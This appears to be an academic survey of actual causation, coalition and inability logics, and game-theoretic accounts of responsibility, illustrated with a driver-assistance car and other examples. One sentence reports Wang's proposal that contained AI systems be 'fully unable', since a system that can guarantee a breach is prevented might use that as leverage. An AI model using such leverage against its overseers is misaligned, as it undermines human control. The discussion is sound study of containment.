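Some verdicts seem wrong even when the variables are reasonable. Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make Bodyguard look good. Victim drinks the coffee and survives. All three Halpern-Pearl definitions count the antidote as a cause of the survival, because Victim would die if the poisoning were held fixed and the antidote removed. This seems wrong because the antidote only neutralised a threat that it had provoked, and Victim would have survived without it.

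This problem is directly relevant to agents because AC2 holds Assassin's action fixed at its actual value, even though Assassin was responding to Bodyguard and would have acted differently if Bodyguard had.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded from problem cases like these that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations", and added a theory of what normally happens. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later developed a version in which a witness counts only if the imagined situation is at least as normal as the actual one. A situation in which Assassin poisons the coffee and there is no antidote contradicts the story, so it is less normal than what happened, and Bodyguard's antidote is no longer a cause.

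The repair is harder to defend than it looks, because the case for Suzy also relies on a strange situation. Her only witnesses freeze Billy's miss, so Billy must throw with perfect aim at an intact bottle and not hit it. Chockler and Halpern noticed that one might reject this situation as unreasonable. Under the 2001 definition, Suzy would still be a cause, because one could instead suppose that Billy hadn't thrown. The 2015 definition doesn't allow that, so anyone who rejects the frozen miss is left with the two throws as a joint cause, in which Billy's throw counts as much as Suzy's. A defender of the repair therefore needs a ranking of situations that allows a perfect throw to miss inexplicably but doesn't allow an assassin to act without a motive. Such a ranking is possible, but it has to be added to the structural equations.

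Normality does not resolve every legal case either. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 80 kilograms to kill the fish, A's pollution is a but-for cause and B's is not a cause at all, although the law would typically treat B as a contributor. Halpern suggests assessing B's blame instead. If B had thought A equally likely to dump 30 kilograms or 100, B's degree of blame would be 1/2, because with 30 from A, the fish would have died only if B polluted too. This seems about right, but it means that B is partly to blame for deaths it did not cause.

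### Rival definitions

The philosopher Ned Hall's "H-account" also tests for dependence after changing some variables, but it is stricter because every variable on the causal path must keep its actual value when the variables off the path change. The account fails in a simple election where two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote, and a machine adds up the votes before announcing that the measure has passed. Showing that either vote made a difference requires removing the other, which lowers the machine's total from 2 to 1. The total is on the path, so neither vote is a cause under the H-account. Under the 2015 definition, the two votes together are a cause and each is part of it.

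Hitchcock's 2001 definition tests one causal path at a time, holding everything off that path at its actual value. Suppose A switches on both B and C, and D comes on if either does. Without A, D would have stayed off, so A is a but-for cause. But testing the path through B means holding C on, which keeps D on even without A. The path through C fails in the same way, because B is held on. By this definition A did not cause D, which is hard to accept.

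Sander Beckers, another critic of the Halpern-Pearl definitions, bases an account of causation on which values of a variable's parents were sufficient to fix its value. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) uses sequences of actions instead of structural equations. It builds on an earlier definition in which the primary cause of an effect is the action that made it true, provided nothing later made it false again. Earlier actions count as indirect causes if they made the primary cause possible.

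This handles preemption easily because the description includes the order of events, so the rock that reaches the bottle first is the cause of its breaking. It can also give the opposite result from a counterfactual test. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, a power plant's cooling system fails, engineers repair it, and it fails again. The repair is an indirect cause of the system's final broken state, because the system could not have failed a second time while it was still broken. Under the but-for test, the repair is not a cause, because the system would have stayed broken without it.

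For effects that develop continuously, such as a rising core temperature, Khan and colleagues give two definitions of a primary cause, one based on which actions contribute to the effect, and prove them equivalent. They also show that the causes pass a modified but-for test, in which the effect no longer follows once the cause and any actions it preempted are removed from the sequence. Halpern's test instead holds fixed the fact that the preempted action failed to produce the effect.

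There is no agreed way to settle these disagreements. Researchers test definitions against intuitions about stories, and they invent new stories faster than new definitions. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition of causation is the right one, and proposes judging definitions by their usefulness instead.

### Finding all the causes

The car model has only six variables, so one can find causes in it by hand, but the search is hard in larger models. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* proves that deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete. Given a proposed witness and alternative value, one can check AC2 quickly by solving the equations once, but there may be exponentially many witnesses to try. For causes of several events, one must also show that no smaller subset of them would suffice, which makes the problem complete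 for a slightly harder class called D^P. Checking causes under the earlier definitions is harder still in general, because one must also check the outcome under many combinations of frozen variables.

Assigning responsibility can require a complete list of causes, and until 2026 no known algorithm was guaranteed to produce one. Exact methods returned a single smallest cause, and more flexible methods could miss causes. Woydt and colleagues give an algorithm that provably lists every actual cause under the 2015 definition and nothing else. It starts from the opposite of what happened (for example, the bottle not shattering) and works backwards through the equations to find all the combinations of values that would have produced that outcome. Testing a candidate cause and witness then takes a single lookup instead of a search through alternative values.

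The number of lookups can still reach 3^a, where a is the number of modeled variables upstream of the outcome, because each variable could be part of the cause, part of the witness, or neither. With 14 such variables, that is almost 4.8 million combinations. In tests on random models with true-or-false variables, pruning removed most of the sets the algorithm would otherwise have had to examine, and the algorithm was typically more than ten times as fast as a brute-force search.

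All 390 test models, with 3 to 15 variables, finished on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, but attempts with 16 variables ran out of memory. Each extra true-or-false variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so doubling the memory allows about one more variable. Fifteen variables are enough for textbook cases and small accident reports, but far too few for a detailed model of a real vehicle.

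### One past context

Even a complete list of causes describes only one course of events. In all three rows of the responsibility table, the car has the same equations and the driver can prevent a collision by braking, but the driver's degree of responsibility is 0 in the top row, 1/2 in the middle row and 0 in the bottom row. The top value is 0 because the driver had the power to prevent a crash and didn't use it, and the bottom value is 0 because there was no crash to prevent.

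A high degree is no better as a measure of power. The detector has degree 1 when the driver is distracted, but only because the assistant responds to its signal. AC2 cannot reveal this dependence because it holds the context fixed and lets agents outside the candidate cause only repeat what they did or follow their equations.

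## Ability and inability: what agents can ensure whatever others do

Measuring an agent's power requires asking what it could achieve if the other agents stopped behaving as usual. Computer scientists met this problem when checking designs with many independent parts. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gives the example of a computer with several processors, none of which should ever be permanently locked out of a memory cell. In an older logic, engineers could state only that all the processors together could always give a particular processor access. They wanted the stronger guarantee that the processor could get access no matter what the others did.

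### Games, strategies and "can ensure"

Alur and colleagues state such guarantees using a concurrent game structure, which consists of:

- a finite set of players and a finite set of states,
- a list of the basic statements that are true in each state,
- at least one available move for each player in each state, and
- a transition function, which gives the next state for every combination of moves.

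All players move at once, but a player with only one available move has no real choice, so games in which players take turns are a special case. A strategy is a plan that gives a player's move after every possible finite history of states. For a group of players A and a condition φ on how the game unfolds, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in a state if

there are strategies for the members of A such that, for all strategies of the other players, φ comes out true.

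The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ uses the coalition operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ and means "A can ensure φ". The condition φ can concern the next state, every later state, or what happens until some event.

In one of Alur and colleagues' examples, a train may ask a gate controller for permission to enter a crossing. The controller may grant, deny or delay the request, and a train with permission may enter or give the permission up. The controller can ensure that the train stays out forever by never granting a request, but it can't ensure that the train enters, because the train may never ask. The train can't ensure this alone either, but the two together can.

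"Whatever the others do" covers only what the model allows them to do. If we add a fairness constraint, under which a controller who receives endless requests must eventually grant one, the train can now ensure that it enters by continuing to ask. Claims about ability therefore depend on which behaviour the model permits, much as claims about causes depend on the choice of variables.

A computer can check these claims by working backwards. To find the states from which the controller can keep the train out forever, it starts with all the states where the train is outside. It then deletes any state from which the controller can't force the next state to be in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game structure, but the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables in the system.

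### Why the order matters

Suppose a building has two doors. A burglar chooses one to try and, at the same moment, a guard chooses one to watch. The burglar gets in if they choose different doors. Whichever door the guard watches, the other would let the burglar in, but no single door works against both of the guard's choices, so the burglar can't ensure entry. The guard can't ensure that the burglar stays out either, because the burglar might try the unwatched door. Game theorists call this structure matching pennies, after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

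If we swapped the quantifiers and required only that, for every strategy of the others, the agent has some strategy that works, both the burglar and the guard would count as able to win. This weaker condition describes an agent who sees the others' choice before making its own.

Alur and colleagues show why this difference matters with two games in which one player sets a variable x and the other sets a variable y. In the first game, the second player chooses y independently. In the second, that player can choose a rule for setting y, such as "copy x" or "do the opposite of x". The same sequences of states can occur in both games, but the player who sets y can keep the two variables equal forever only in the second game. A complete list of the possible sequences is therefore not enough to determine what each player can ensure.

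### The car's table of coalitions

Suppose there is an obstacle in front of the car (O = 1), and the driver (HD), the detector (ODS) and the driving assistant (DA) can each do anything instead of following their equations. The collision equation of Kerkhove and colleagues then reduces to Col = HD and DA, so the car crashes exactly when both the driver and the assistant keep driving.

| Group | Can ensure no collision? | Can ensure a collision? |
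|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No |
| ODS | No | No |
| HD | Yes | No |
| DA | Yes | No |
| HD and ODS | Yes | No |
| DA and ODS | Yes | No |
| HD and DA | Yes | Yes |
| HD, DA and ODS | Yes | Yes |

Any group containing the driver or the assistant can ensure that there is no collision, because either can brake. Only groups containing both can ensure a collision. The detector alone can ensure neither, and adding it to a group never changes what the group can ensure. The driver's attention does not change the table, because it affects the outcome only through the driver's equation, which no longer applies.

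Being able to ensure an outcome is therefore different from causing it. When the driver was distracted, the detector caused the safe outcome but could not have ensured it, because the coalition operator allows for an assistant that ignores every signal. The driver could have ensured the safe outcome but did nothing to cause it.

### Different meanings of "cannot"

"The burglar cannot get in" might mean that no choice of door guarantees entry, written ¬⟨⟨burglar⟩⟩entry, or that the guard can keep the burglar out, written ⟨⟨guard⟩⟩¬entry. The second claim implies the first, because if the burglar could ensure entry and the guard could ensure the opposite, the burglar would both get in and stay out when they played those strategies. The first does not imply the second, because when both choose a door at the same time, neither can ensure the outcome they want. Alur and colleagues point out that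 the two claims are equivalent in turn-based games, where only one player chooses at a time.

In security, knowing that an intruder can't ensure a break-in is only weak assurance. A burglar who picks one of two doors at random still gets in half the time, whichever door the guard watches. The building's owner should want the stronger claim that the defenders can ensure there is no break-in.

*A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) studies the weaker claim in Coalition Logic, a version of the coalition operator for single-step games. If a group can't ensure a goal, neither can any part of the group, and the group can't ensure a more demanding goal either. But two groups that can't ensure a goal separately may be able to ensure it together, as the driver and the assistant can ensure a collision. An outcome that all the agents together can't ensure is impossible in that step.

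### Full inability

Neither the driver nor the detector can ensure a collision alone, but the driver can prevent one and the detector can't. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes such cases by whether a group can ensure φ and whether it can ensure not-φ. The last column below applies this classification to the car, where φ is "there is a collision".

| Category | Ensure φ? | Ensure not-φ? | Wang's example | In the car |
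|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Yes | Yes | A dictator | Driver and assistant together |
| Positive determination | Yes | No | One of several monitors who can each trigger a shutdown | No group |
| Adverse determination | No | Yes | A board member with a veto | Driver alone, or assistant alone |
| Full inability | No | No | One player in matching pennies | Detector alone |

Wang's logic of full inability keeps the principles of Coalition Logic:

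- Every group can ensure what is true in any case, and no group can ensure a contradiction.
- A group that can ensure φ can ensure anything that follows from φ.
- If one group can ensure φ and another can ensure ψ, and they have no members in common, together they can ensure both.
- If φ is possible, all the agents together can ensure it.

It then adds one axiom for a new operator, FI:

FI_A(φ) ↔ ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ ∧ ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬φ.

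Wang proves that the system is sound and complete, meaning that its theorems are exactly the formulas that hold in every model. Deciding whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-complete, as it is in Coalition Logic. But the axiom only defines FI, so one can always replace FI with the axiom's right-hand side, and the system proves nothing about ability that Coalition Logic could not already prove.

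The operator does make some useful facts easier to see, such as Wang's theorem that if a group has full control over φ, everyone outside the group is fully unable with respect to φ. In the car, the driver and assistant have full control over whether there is a collision, so the detector must be fully unable, without any need to check its options. The converse fails in matching pennies, where both players are fully unable and neither has full control.

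Another theorem lets someone verifying a system skip claims of intermediate strength when the agent can neither ensure nor rule out the strongest claim or the weakest one. Suppose a player draws a card from a face-down pack while someone else decides how to shuffle it. The player can neither ensure nor rule out the ace of hearts, and the same is true of a red card. It must then also be true of a heart, because ensuring a heart would ensure a red card, and ruling out hearts would rule out the ace.

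Wang suggests full inability as a requirement for containing AI systems, because a system that can guarantee that no breach occurs might use that power as leverage. Wang also warns that full inability doesn't guarantee safety. It can even count against safety. Wang defines a "robustness degree" as the size of the smallest group that can settle an issue either way. The car has a robustness degree of 1 for collisions, because the driver can brake alone. If the brakes were removed and the car could avoid the obstacle only when the driver and the assistant happened to swerve the same way, its degree would rise to 2, but the car would be less safe.

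Wang's proposal about responsibility is also doubtful. Wang treats a fully unable group as "strategically irrelevant" to the outcome and suggests that it cannot be held responsible for that outcome. Being unable to guarantee safety may excuse someone for failing to guarantee it, but it doesn't excuse sabotage. Suppose a mechanic secretly switches off the detector, knowing that the driver is distracted and that the assistant brakes only when it gets a signal, and the car crashes. The mechanic clearly caused the collision and is to blame, despite being fully unable with respect to it, since either of the others could have braked.

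The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Wang's own discussion of "dummy" players, who never add to the power of any group they join. Each player in matching pennies is fully unable alone but indispensable to the pair, and so is not a dummy.

### Kenny's cards and the lucky darts player

Philosophers have long debated whether ability is a kind of possibility. Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, argued that the logic of abilities does not follow the same formal rules as the logic of possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains his two counterexamples.

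Ability requires more than possibility. If a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime, then hitting it was possible, but that does not mean the player has the ability to hit it. Possibility also distributes over "or". If it is possible to draw a red or black card, then it is possible to draw a red one or possible to draw a black one, because any such card must be one or the other. Ability seems to differ here too, since Kenny said that he had the ability to pick a card that was either red or black, but not the ability to pick a red one on request, or to pick a black one on request.

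Defining ability as what an agent can ensure gives the answer Kenny wanted in both cases. The novice hit the bullseye but had no strategy that guaranteed it. Whichever card a player picks will be red or black, but its color depends on the shuffle. A strategy leads to a set of possible results, and all of them can be "red or black" without all being red or all being black. Wang proves the general point and describes such a player as having coarse-grained control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mark Brown defended the possibility analysis in a similar way in 1988, by defining ability in terms of sets of possible situations instead of single ones.

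This solution to the card case depends on treating the result of the shuffle as undetermined. Once the pack has been shuffled, some position holds a red card, and picking that position would ensure red. The player lacks only the knowledge of which position to pick.

The darts case shows that "can ensure" is stricter than ordinary ability. A good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to make it. But if a gust of wind could deflect any dart, neither the world champion nor a novice can ensure a bullseye. One remedy is to limit the wind in the model, as the fairness constraint limited the gate controller. Another is to require success only in enough nearby situations, as later accounts like Brown's do. "Can ensure" is the right standard for a guarantee, though reliable success seems the better account of skill.

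In *Inexact Ability*, Loets also defends a more conservative reply to Kenny, that ability does distribute over "or" but seems not to because people often hear "able to draw a red card" as "able to draw a red card intentionally". Similarly, someone who can raise their voice may seem unable to raise it by any precise number of decibels, even though every increase is by some precise number. People can intend to speak louder without intending an exact volume, which would explain the apparent inability.

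Loets may well be right about the English word "able", but this would not affect the coalition operator, which provably fails to distribute over "or". The explanation in terms of intentions also covers only agents and their actions, so it is hard to apply to an obstacle detector, whereas the coalition operator applies to anything with a choice of moves.

### Seeing to it that something happens

"Can ensure" overstates agents' power because it covers outcomes that will happen whatever anyone does. On a clear road the car can't hit an obstacle, so every group of agents can ensure that it doesn't, including the group with no members. If there is an obstacle in the road, the driver "can ensure" that it is there.

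STIT logics, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", offer a solution. The philosophers Nuel Belnap and John Horty developed a version in which time branches into many possible futures and an agent's choice rules some of them out. An agent sees to it that φ if φ holds in every future its choice leaves open and fails in at least one future that was open before the choice. The second condition excludes outcomes that were already settled. Ability is then the possibility of seeing to something. As Loets explains, ability in this sense is the possibility of necessitating an outcome, so it need not distribute over "or". This definition also excludes the novice's lucky hit, because the same throw could have missed.

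In a one-step game, we can express this kind of ability with the coalition operator:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ ∧ ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩¬φ.

In words, A can ensure φ, and all the agents together could have ensured the opposite. On a clear road, no combination of actions would produce a collision, so nobody can see to it that there is no collision. With an obstacle, both outcomes are possible, so the car's table of coalitions is unchanged.

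Under the extra condition, an agent who can see to something may be unable to see to what follows from it. The driver can see to it that there is an obstacle and no collision, but can't see to it that there is an obstacle. This result is sensible, but it violates the Coalition Logic principle about consequences, and Wang's theorem about intermediate claims fails for this kind of ability.

STIT logics also describe what agents actually did, but their results differ from those of actual causation. Suppose there is an obstacle and the driver is attentive, so the driver and the assistant both brake. If they choose at the same moment, each sees to it that there is no collision, whereas neither alone is a cause under Halpern's definition. If the assistant chooses a moment later, only the driver sees to it, because the driver's choice has already ensured that there is no collision. When the driver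 is distracted, the detector's signal is a but-for cause of the safe outcome, but the detector does not see to it, because the assistant could have ignored the signal.

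## Translating causes into strategies

When the driver is distracted, the detector causes the car to stop safely but cannot ensure that it does. Kerkhove and colleagues relate these two facts precisely by translating a structural causal model into a concurrent game structure. The translation turns claims about what an agent caused into claims about what strategies it had, and shows which assumption about the other agents separates causing from ensuring.

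### Building the car's game tree

The translation first divides the modeled variables into agent variables, which agents control directly, and environment variables. In the car, the agent variables are the driver's choice (HD), the detector's report (ODS) and the driving assistant's choice (DA). The obstacle (O), the driver's attention (Att) and the collision (Col) are environment variables. The translation also needs a context, here an obstacle and a distracted driver.

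Each agent variable has a rank, which determines when its agent moves. A variable's rank must be higher than the rank of anything that influences it, so agents move after the agents they respond to. HD and ODS depend only on environment variables, so the driver and the detector move first, at the same time. DA depends on HD and ODS, so the assistant moves next.

An agent moves by choosing a value for its variable, and each move is an intervention. If the driver plays HD = 1, the constant 1 replaces the driver's equation. To label a state, one solves the causal model with all moves so far imposed as interventions.

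The game has one starting state, in which nobody has moved and the label is the ordinary solution of the equations. The driver and the detector have two moves each, which lead to four middle states. The assistant then has two moves in each of these, which gives eight final states:

| Driver and detector | Assistant's equation | If it brakes | If it keeps driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes, no signal | Brake | Safe | Safe |
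| Driver brakes, signal | Brake | Safe | Safe |
| Driver keeps driving, no signal | Keep driving | Safe | Collision |
| Driver keeps driving, signal | Brake | Safe | Collision |

The label of a middle state is only a forecast. In the third row, the label already includes a collision because the assistant's equation makes it keep driving, but the assistant can still brake and prevent the collision. In a final state every agent has moved, so the label is exactly what the causal model predicts under those three interventions.

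The ranking is not always unique. In *A Transition System for Causality and Strategic Responsibility*, Kerkhove (2024) has Suzy move before Billy in the tree for the rock example, although neither throw affects the other. Kerkhove and colleagues point out that their theorems hold for any ranking that puts causes before effects.

Claims about what an agent can ensure are more sensitive to the ranking. In the two-door example, the burglar can't ensure entry if both agents move at the same time. But if the guard has a lower rank and so moves first, the burglar sees which door the guard is watching and can always choose the other. The causal graph permits both rankings because neither choice affects the other. Proving a guarantee with the tree therefore requires knowing the real order of events and what each agent sees.

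### Strategies against default behaviour

An agent's equation also defines a strategy, in which the agent makes the move the equation prescribes given the earlier moves. Default behaviour is the combination of these strategies. If all three agents follow their strategies, the driver keeps driving, the detector signals, the assistant brakes, and the game reaches the same outcome as the original model.

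Kerkhove and colleagues prove that if some agents play fixed values X = x and the others follow their default behaviour, the final state matches the causal model under do(X = x). The proof goes through the ranks in order. Each agent's value is either the one it plays or the one its equation computes from earlier values, which already match the model. Environment variables follow their equations in both cases.

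If the detector sends no signal and the others follow their equations, the car crashes. The detector therefore has a strategy that produces a collision against the others' default behaviour. It can't ensure a collision, because the strategy would have to work even against an assistant that brakes without a signal while the driver keeps driving, which the default assistant never does.

Under the central theorem, a group's actions were a but-for cause of an outcome φ if and only if the group had a strategy that would have ensured not-φ if the other agents had kept to their default behaviour. Two further versions cover causes that have a witness (variables that the Halpern-Pearl test holds at their actual values). The first uses a game built from a model in which the witness is already fixed. The second applies when agents control all the witness variables, and it adds those agents to the group.

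The direction from causes to strategies is easy. If X = x caused φ, then by definition some alternative setting x′ makes φ false while the witness stays fixed, and playing x′ is the required strategy.

### Repairing the theorem

The other direction, from strategies to causes, fails for groups. The detector and the assistant together have a strategy for a collision, since the assistant can keep driving whatever the detector does. By the theorem, their two actions together are a cause of the safe outcome. But the assistant's braking is a cause by itself, so the pair violates the requirement that a cause have no unnecessary parts. The proof does not address this requirement. Without the requirement, one could add any bystander to a successful group and the larger group would still count as a cause.

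The version with witness agents has another gap, because the theorem doesn't require these agents to repeat their actual moves, although its proof assumes they do. Suppose the driver's failure to brake (HD = 1) is the proposed cause of the safe outcome, and the assistant's braking (DA = 0) is the witness. The driver and the assistant have a joint strategy for a collision, in which both keep driving. The theorem therefore implies that the distracted driver's failure to brake caused the car to stop safely. But the strategy works only because the assistant departs from its actual move, which a witness must not do. If the assistant's braking stays fixed, nothing the driver does can produce a crash.

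Kerkhove's 2024 statement of the result has the same form, and Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, repeats the but-for version for groups. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) had already avoided the problem with minimality in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, which translates causal models into game trees where every modeled variable is a player. They call a group causally responsible for an outcome if it could have avoided the outcome while the others kept to their strategies, and no smaller part of the group could have. They prove that this definition matches but-for causation.

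With both repairs, the following results survive:

- **One agent.** Its action is a but-for cause of φ if and only if the agent has a strategy for not-φ against everyone else's default behaviour. The original theorem is correct here.
- **A group without a witness.** Its actions are a minimal set that passes the but-for test if and only if the group has such a strategy and no smaller part of the group does.
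- **A group with witness agents.** Its actions pass the Halpern-Pearl counterfactual test with that witness if and only if the group has a strategy for not-φ while the witness agents repeat their actual moves and everyone else follows their default behaviour. To be an actual cause, the group must also have no smaller part that passes the test with any witness.

The car with an attentive driver is a test case for this translation. Two minimal groups have a strategy that leads to a collision if the other agents follow their default behaviour: the driver and the assistant, and the driver and the detector. These groups match two of the four actual causes of the safe outcome. The other two causes have no matching group because they include the driver's attention, which no agent in the game controls.

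The equivalence holds because, once the behaviour of everyone outside the group is fixed, choosing a strategy amounts to choosing values for the group's variables, which is an intervention. The translation also allows two easily confused claims to be stated in a common setting. The detector could have produced a collision if the others followed their equations, but it could not have ensured one whatever the others did.

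### Suzy, Billy and the bodyguard

A witness can be a fact that no agent controls. For Suzy's throw, the witness is the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. In a game where only the children move, Suzy can't save the bottle by not throwing, because Billy throws by default. The minimal group that can save it contains both children. Recovering Halpern's verdict requires a new game built from a model in which Billy's rock always misses.

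Baier and colleagues prefer the verdict that includes both children. They object to imagining that Billy's rock misses, because a miss is not an agent's choice. They also compare the children to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time, each unaware of the other. Physics may determine which bullet arrives first, but we would hold both assassins responsible.

This is a good argument for blaming both assassins equally, but a weaker one for saying that both caused the death. Many courts would convict one of murder and the other of attempted murder. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that a player can be causally responsible in the game while belonging to no actual cause, and so have a Chockler-Halpern degree of responsibility of 0, as is true of Billy.

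The game handles the example of Bodyguard's antidote better. Assassin adds poison only if the antidote is there, and in the game this rule becomes Assassin's strategy. Without the antidote, Assassin would add no poison and Victim would still survive, so Bodyguard is not causally responsible for the survival. Without a theory of what is normal, the Halpern-Pearl definitions imply that Bodyguard is responsible, because they allow the poisoning to be held fixed while the antidote is removed.

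Holding facts fixed gives the intuitive answer for Suzy, whose rival was too late, but not for Bodyguard, whose opponent was responding. Letting the other agents respond gives the intuitive answer only for Bodyguard.

### Limits of the translation

Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge that their result for actual causes is useful only to someone who already knows the witness. One can find but-for causes by looking for strategies in the tree, but the tree doesn't show which facts to hold fixed to test for an actual cause.

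Each tree also covers only one context. The car example has four contexts, so an investigator who doesn't know whether there was an obstacle or whether the driver was attentive needs four trees. Kerkhove and colleagues suggest that a game structure representing agents' knowledge might solve this.

The causal model must also be deterministic and acyclic, with finitely many values for each variable. Probabilities would require a different kind of game, and Kerkhove adds that many probabilistic models have real-valued variables, whose values one might have to group into finitely many ranges. Loops are harder to accommodate because, if two agents each respond to the other, no ranking puts causes before effects, and the construction doesn't determine who moves first.

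The size of the game tree is a practical obstacle. With 20 agents who each have two options, the tree has more than a million final states. It grows only linearly with a table that lists every equation's output for every combination of inputs, but that table is itself enormous. Because the tree can be exponentially larger than the causal model it came from, the same caution applies to a claim by Baier and colleagues that games make responsibility easier to compute. They can check whether a group is responsible in time polynomial in the size of the tree, while checking an actual cause in a causal model is complete for the harder class D^P.

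Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2026), in *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures*, handle large causal models by simplifying them. They prove that simplifying a causal model and then translating it gives the same game as translating it first and then simplifying. They also prove that a causal dependency in the simplified model implies one in the detailed model, so an analyst can look for causes in the simplified model and apply the conclusions to the detailed one.

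### Responsible for causing it, or for being able to prevent it?

Kerkhove presents the translation as an attempt to unify causal definitions of responsibility with definitions based on the ability to prevent an outcome, such as the one in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019). The repaired theorem unifies them if "could have prevented" means that the group could have prevented the outcome given the others' default behaviour, but not if it means that the group could have prevented it whatever the others did.

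Baier and colleagues distinguish three kinds of responsibility, each of which belongs to minimal groups:

- **Forward responsibility:** the group can avoid the outcome from the start, whatever the others do.
- **Strategic backward responsibility:** at some point in the actual course of events, the group could have guaranteed avoiding the outcome from then on, given what its members knew.
- **Causal backward responsibility:** the group could have avoided the outcome if the others had kept to their actual strategies.

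Suppose a car accident leaves three victims in need of first aid. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can save one victim. Any three bystanders can ensure that everyone survives, so every group of three has forward responsibility for a death. Now suppose that the first and third bystanders help, the second and fourth don't, and one victim dies. Only the fourth has strategic responsibility, because one victim was left by then and helping would have saved them. The second bystander couldn't ensure that everyone survived, because the later arrivals might not have helped.

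The result is different for causal responsibility. If the third bystander would have helped in any case, the second would have saved the last victim by helping. The second bystander is therefore as causally responsible as the fourth, but could not have known it.

Baier and colleagues also connect guarantees made in advance with verdicts reached afterwards. If no player forgets anything, a group has forward responsibility exactly when, for every possible course of events with the bad outcome, it contains a strategically responsible group, and no smaller group meets this condition.

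The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide responsibility among individuals. If the individuals join a group one at a time in random order, each one's share is the probability that their joining makes the group able to avoid the outcome.

Suppose that only the first bystander helps and the others would refuse whatever anyone else did. Saving everyone would take help from two of the other three, so each of them has a causal share of 1/3. Suppose instead that the fourth bystander would have helped if the third had. The third could have saved both victims by setting an example, so the third has a share of 2/3, while the second and fourth have 1/6 each. The same people helped and the same people died in both versions. The shares differ only because of what the fourth bystander would have done, which witnesses couldn't have observed.

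Knowledge also matters in Chockler and Halpern's firing squad example, where nobody knows which of the ten marksmen has the live bullet. They could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival only by all acting together, so each has a strategic share of 1/10. The marksman with the live bullet has a causal share of 1. The strategic and causal shares equal the degrees of blame and responsibility, respectively, although they are calculated differently.

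### Requiring both

A group may meet one standard and fail the other, so some researchers require both. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) describes the world as a sequence of steps at which all agents move at the same time. A group is causally responsible if all its members contributed to the same minimal chain of moves that produced the outcome. Doing nothing never counts as a contribution.

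In the main example, two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison in a drink. A waiter serves it at the next step, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter hadn't served the drink, the second killer would have served it one step later. The outcome is an attempted murder.

| Group | Contributed to it? | Could have prevented it? | Combined responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
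| Both killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiter | Yes | No | No |
| Guard | No | Yes | No |

The waiter and the guard show that neither kind of responsibility implies the other. Karimian and colleagues call the third column "strategic" responsibility, which can mislead, because it keeps the other agents' strategies fixed and so is close to what Baier and colleagues call causal. Karimian and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't require the group to be minimal. The two killers, for example, aren't a minimal group, because half a dose isn't lethal and either one alone could have prevented the outcome.

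In a structural causal model of this story, the waiter's action would be an actual cause, with the second killer's failure to serve the drink as the witness. The repaired theorem applies because this witness belongs to an agent. If the second killer repeats the same moves, the waiter can prevent the attempt by not serving.

The waiter lacks combined responsibility only because the second killer had a backup plan. If there had been no plan, an equally ignorant waiter could have prevented the outcome and would have had combined responsibility. A waiter who knew about the poison would still have none as long as the plan existed. Karimian and colleagues regard the waiter's lack of combined responsibility as fitting for an innocent bystander, but their definition gives this result for the wrong reason, since the waiter's ignorance makes no difference. They recognise that a fuller account needs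 the agents' knowledge, goals and obligations, and they leave open how to divide a group's responsibility among its members.

### When the outcome is a matter of chance

When outcomes are probabilistic, prevention is a matter of degree. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two autonomous cars approaching a snowy junction, each of which can brake or not. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with a probability of 20 percent for car 1 and 60 percent for car 2. The cars crash if neither stops.

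Suppose neither car brakes. For each group of cars J, let v(J) be the lowest possible probability of a crash when the cars in J stick to their actual strategies and the others do whatever best avoids one:

- v(both cars) = 1, since neither brakes.
- v(car 1) = 0.6, since car 2 brakes and may slide.
- v(car 2) = 0.2, since car 1 brakes and may slide.
- v(no cars) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, since both brake and both may slide.

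Each car's share is the average amount by which its refusal to brake raises the probability of a crash, over the two orders in which the cars could join the group:

Car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88, the difference between the actual probability of a crash and the unavoidable 0.12. Car 1 has the larger share because braking would have lowered the probability more in its case. This division is reasonable if the grip of each car's tires is a given. But if the owner of car 2 chose to drive on worn tires, the model omits the most important decision.

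These shares depend on the cars' strategies, not on what happened. If car 1 doesn't brake and car 2 does, car 1's share is 0.48 and car 2's is 0, whether car 2 slides into the junction or stops in time. The shares therefore measure responsibility for a risk, unlike actual causation, which concerns an event that occurred.

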